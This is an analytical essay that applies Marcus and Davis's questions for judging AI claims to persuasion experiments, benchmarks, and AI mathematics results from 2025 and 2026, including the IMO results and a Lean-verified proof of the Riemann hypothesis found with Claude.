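In a separate experiment, the AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade strangers to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by less than 7. But canvassers and debaters normally talk to people instead of typing, so both groups were working in an unfamiliar medium. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

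The AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank with time. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. The answer to "how much better" therefore depends at least on whether someone wants a donation today or a vote next year.

### Retraining and general-purpose models

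One could object that the questions about generality and robustness belong to 2019. Back then, developers usually had to retrain a system before it could do a different task, so it made sense to ask how much retraining a new task would take. Today the same model can write an essay, analyze a spreadsheet and argue about British policy without retraining. Some tests now measure this flexibility directly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out what to do. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the model beat the human baseline for using actions efficiently on 96 percent of the levels.

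The objection is right about the word "retraining", but people still adapt general-purpose models to particular tasks, mostly by writing instructions and building software around them. The persuasive AI systems used a strategy that earlier research had found to be the most effective. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent, but the newer models also had better supporting software, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. The modern form of Marcus's question is how much of this preparation a result needed, and whether an ordinary user would have it.

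Training can also make a benchmark a poor guide to other work. Hong and colleagues compare some models to a high school student whose teachers prepare him for the SAT, and note that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade. The 17-point difference between two models that tie on Epoch's index shows how much such scores can miss. Someone who wants to use a model for their own job will learn more by giving it last month's work, including the messy files and vague instructions, and checking how much they would have to fix.

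## Reading the mathematics results of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, AI systems tied with teenagers at a mathematics competition. Sixteen months later, one of those systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus, sometimes with Davis, commented on many of the steps in between. Their commentaries don't cite the 2019 list, but they cover much the same questions, and some include forecasts.

### The 2025 Olympiad

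The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high school students, who have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for a gold medal. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, reported that 45 of the 630 human contestants had the same score and 26 did better. Both models solved the first five problems and got no points for the sixth, which only six people solved completely.

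Question 4 therefore had an unusually precise answer. Davis and Marcus found the result "awfully impressive". But when an OpenAI researcher tweeted that it might come to look like a moon landing, they replied that a 45-way tie for 27th place in a high school contest was not comparable. The testing conditions were less clear. The Olympiad's organizers supervised DeepMind's model and graded its proofs, while OpenAI ran its own test and hired its own judges. Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand.

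Davis and Marcus ended by listing what they still wanted to know. They asked how the systems worked and how the companies had trained them, which is close to question 1, and whether the systems could handle other kinds of problems, which is question 2. They also asked what each problem had cost, and whether the models had given up on problem 6, made partial progress or invented a nonsensical answer. The last two questions are not among the original six, but their answers would help someone decide whether to rely on such a system.

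Even a precise comparison with humans may reveal little about progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. In May, DeepMind's model had already solved a problem rated 30, and an older DeepMind system had solved one rated 40 the year before. The contest had no problems in the range where new abilities would have shown up, so a slightly improved model and a greatly improved one could both have scored 35 points. Epoch AI did see a gain in reliability, because the models had only one submission and still produced five proofs without a logical gap.

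### Counting the failures

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) printed an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who explained that mathematicians had found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewritten it as a shorter proof. Most people who had worked on the conjecture believed it and had tried to prove it, while the model searched persistently for a counterexample.

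Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many prompts had failed: "we have a numerator but not a denominator". One success in two attempts would make the same headline as one in five hundred, but it would indicate a very different system.

In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved or made progress on ten major problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who admitted that the company had tried other major problems without success. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, a model already on the market, and it solved five within a day. Marcus mocked OpenAI for not having a control group.

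An older model's results with the same budget would have been useful, but Alpöge's test is hard to interpret. Knowing that a problem can be solved helps, since one can then keep trying. But the ten problems were ones that Astra had solved, and Fable might have solved others where Astra failed. A fair comparison would give both models the whole original list.

OpenAI's next release came closer to disclosing how many problems the model had attempted. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Marcus's *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) objected the next day that "We know nothing about the failure rate." According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model worked from a list of about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)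 reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. The success rate was therefore about 372/4,000, or 9 percent.

Some problems had more than one manuscript, so dividing the number of manuscripts by 4,000 would overstate the rate at 18 percent. The 9 percent figure includes partial progress, so the rate for full solutions must be lower. The 9 percent also applies only to problems that OpenAI chose, and more attempts at each one might have raised it. The list presumably consisted of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, so a low percentage doesn't make the system weak. But someone who brings the model their own open problem should expect it to fail most of the time.

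### What a formal proof settles

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. None of the three came with code in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, whereas about 45 percent of the manuscripts did. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

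A reader still has to find out which theorem the kernel accepted. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless programmer might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, which would make it false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but would not accept a proof of it.

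A valid proof can also establish something other than what the reader expects. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes how three researchers showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, did not correspond to the written proof.

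Buzzard therefore recommends checking that the Lean statement means the same as the one in the paper, that the code compiles, that the code really proves that statement, and that the proof doesn't depend on a bug in Lean's kernel. The last check is necessary because Lean has had such bugs, and Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that some of them once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He also notes that nobody has yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though people have retracted several without one.

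### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Aaronson gives an easier version, which compares the true number of primes up to *n* with the number one would expect if each number *x* had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime. It says that the difference is not much larger than √*n*. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million. The estimate is too high by about 130, and √*n* is 1,000.

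On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. He released it as 17.4 million lines of Lean with no paper, having decided not to publish a written version that ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this is narrower than what mathematicians often mean by the generalized hypothesis.

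Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and chosen the direction, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, pointed this out to the many people on social media who thought that AI had solved the problem alone. This is a good use of question 1. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives both a large share of the credit. Alpöge guided the work to a promising analogy with a simpler case, but he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and credits it with the decisive idea. The timeline of the work begins with one of the results OpenAI had released on October 6, so another company's AI contributed too.

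Marcus goes further and says that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof by itself. Alpöge's account shows that he helped a great deal, but not that his help was necessary. To find out, someone would have to give the model the problem without his help, preferably many times.

Outsiders could not try the internal model, but they checked its proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the expert-vetted version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.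 Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

None of this shows how often the model succeeds. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other famous problems people there tried with it, or how many approaches to this one failed. The checks also can't separate Alpöge's ideas from Claude's, because the kernel checks every line the same way, regardless of where the idea came from.

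For question 4, the relevant humans are all the mathematicians who had tried since 1859, and none of them had a complete proof. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft without AI, and another mathematician posted it on the same day. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. But it would be misleading to say that a machine beat these people, since the winning side included a number theorist. It would be more informative to compare Alpöge with Claude to equally good mathematicians without it.

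Questions 2 and 6 apply to the method, because a theorem stays true when conditions change. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists two other results, both about the equations of fluid flow, that Alpöge and his colleagues obtained with heavy use of AI and announced that day. The method therefore works in at least two distant areas of mathematics. But Alpöge took part in all three projects, so they don't show how well the method would work for a less talented mathematician.

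Tao also ranked the three results by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann proof last. According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Marcus complained about its length and said that it had not yet yielded any new techniques or general lessons. The complaint about length was soon outdated, because on November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17.4 million. Rubinstein checked that version as well. A shorter proof isn't necessarily one that people understand, but the original's length clearly had more to do with how Claude had written it than with how long the proof had to be.

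### How far toward genuine AI?

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. His main argument is that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds or thousands of people built over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have no such library, and usually no program can tell whether an answer in those fields is right. Marcus compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalize to much else. He also quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who remarked that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract.

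The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and analyze documents. Marcus's point about verification is stronger, though it isn't clear how much the discovery depended on Lean. Alpöge describes finding the argument with Claude and then says they "also formalized" it, so Lean may have served mainly to check the finished argument. It may also have helped earlier, for instance if Anthropic trained the model on problems with checkable proofs.

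Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, draws the opposite conclusion in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). He argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. He fears that AI systems will be able to improve AI within months, and that each improved system could then build a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, makes a similar argument in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, because the same process might soon produce weapons-grade uranium.

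Yudkowsky also has a partial answer to the missing denominator. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, more often than any other problem. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it, and two years later he was one of the first to check the proof. Because the problem was named in advance, the result is harder to dismiss as a lucky choice of target than earlier ones, where one could suspect that companies had tried many famous problems and announced whichever happened to be easy for AI. It still doesn't provide a success rate, and the P versus NP problem, which is about as famous, remains open.

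Marcus and Yudkowsky both think that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, but they disagree about how much that covers. Some parts of AI research are easy to check. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that someone who makes a program faster can measure the difference. Other parts are not, such as deciding which experiment is worth running or what a strange result means. In Epoch AI's study of its own work, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The proof may therefore provide little evidence about AI's ability to handle contracts, but a good deal about its ability to do the more measurable parts of AI research.

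This exposes a limitation of question 5. Marcus and Davis's "genuine AI" has the flexible understanding of an ordinary adult. A system could fall well short of that and still speed up AI research enough to justify Häggström's concern, so its distance from genuine AI is the wrong measure of how dangerous it is.

### The forecasts

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. In their July 2025 essay, Davis and Marcus called this "pure fantasy" and said that AI had proved only one theorem of middling importance without human help, in 1996. Schmidt's deadline passed around the middle of 2026, shortly after the unit distance result, and one counterexample that mathematicians had to find in a transcript hardly amounts to a world-class mathematician. Taken literally, Schmidt's prediction may have been a few months too early.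 But Davis and Marcus had called it a fantasy, and by the end of November AI had helped to solve the most famous problem in mathematics.

Marcus had been dismissive before. According to Häggström, he accused an OpenAI employee in September 2024 of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. His complaint was about hype and included no dated prediction, but AI solved the problem only 26 months later.

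Nearly everyone else was surprised too. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Tao had recently suggested 2050. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, gave only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Even Claude, asked about a 40-day window, answered 0.05 percent.

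Marcus's surprise therefore does not show that he understood AI worse than other people. But "pure fantasy" expresses more confidence than a late forecast does, because a forecaster whose central estimate is 2035 still considers 2026 possible, while someone who calls an idea a fantasy almost rules it out. In 2024 Marcus also predicted that verifiable methods would help more with mathematics than with other fields, and he counts this as a success. The events of 2026 fit that prediction so far, although he did not predict how much the methods would help.

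The July 2025 essay shows that the forecasts and the questions depend little on each other. Davis and Marcus were right that nobody outside the companies knew what the systems had cost or how general they were. They could have raised these questions without predicting what the next year would bring.

### Objections to question 5

One objection is that judging how much progress a result makes toward genuine AI requires a theory of what intelligence is and how to build it. Someone who agrees with Sutton that general methods and more computing power work best in the end will see the Riemann proof as a large step. Marcus and Davis expected progress from hybrids of learning and explicit reasoning, and the proof might count as a step on their theory too, because Marcus describes Lean as a symbolic AI system. He could have claimed the result as a success for hybrids, but he stressed its narrowness.

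One possible reply comes from Marcus's remarks on the October release. He wrote that OpenAI's system might be a legitimate step toward AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had not disclosed enough to tell. On this view, the reader needs only evidence of how the system does outside mathematics, not a theory. That is sensible, but it makes question 5 the same as question 2. Question 5 adds something only if it requires a judgment about which line of research will eventually succeed, and that judgment is hard to make without a theory.

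Critics also complain that the standard changes after each success. In 2025, Davis and Marcus doubted that Olympiad problems had much to do with research. Once AI was solving research problems, Marcus emphasized that the results might not generalize beyond mathematics, and after the Riemann proof he emphasized the human guidance. Marcus can reply that his goal has been flexible ability across open-ended tasks since 2019, and that an AGI would not have needed Alpöge. That is fair about the goal, but each time he has cited different evidence for how far away it is, and he did not list beforehand which results would count as getting closer. Readers can avoid the same problem by writing down, before the next announcement, what result would change their minds.

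The objection I find hardest to answer on Marcus's behalf is that the list protects readers only from overstatement.

 

The six questions test only whether a result might be less significant than it sounds. Someone who applied them to the Olympiad result would have concluded, correctly, that it was a tie for 27th place with no evidence of generality. They would have had no reason to expect the Riemann proof sixteen months later, because the questions are for judging one result at a time and don't cover how quickly results are improving.

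Marcus's commentaries offer a partial defense, that overstatement is the more common error. After the October release he described social media as a cheering section that didn't know what it was applauding, and in November many people wrongly believed that Claude had worked alone. But the forecasters who expected the proof in 2035 or 2050 were making the opposite error at the same time. A seventh question, about what the best system could do on the same task a year earlier, would have helped them more than any of the six.
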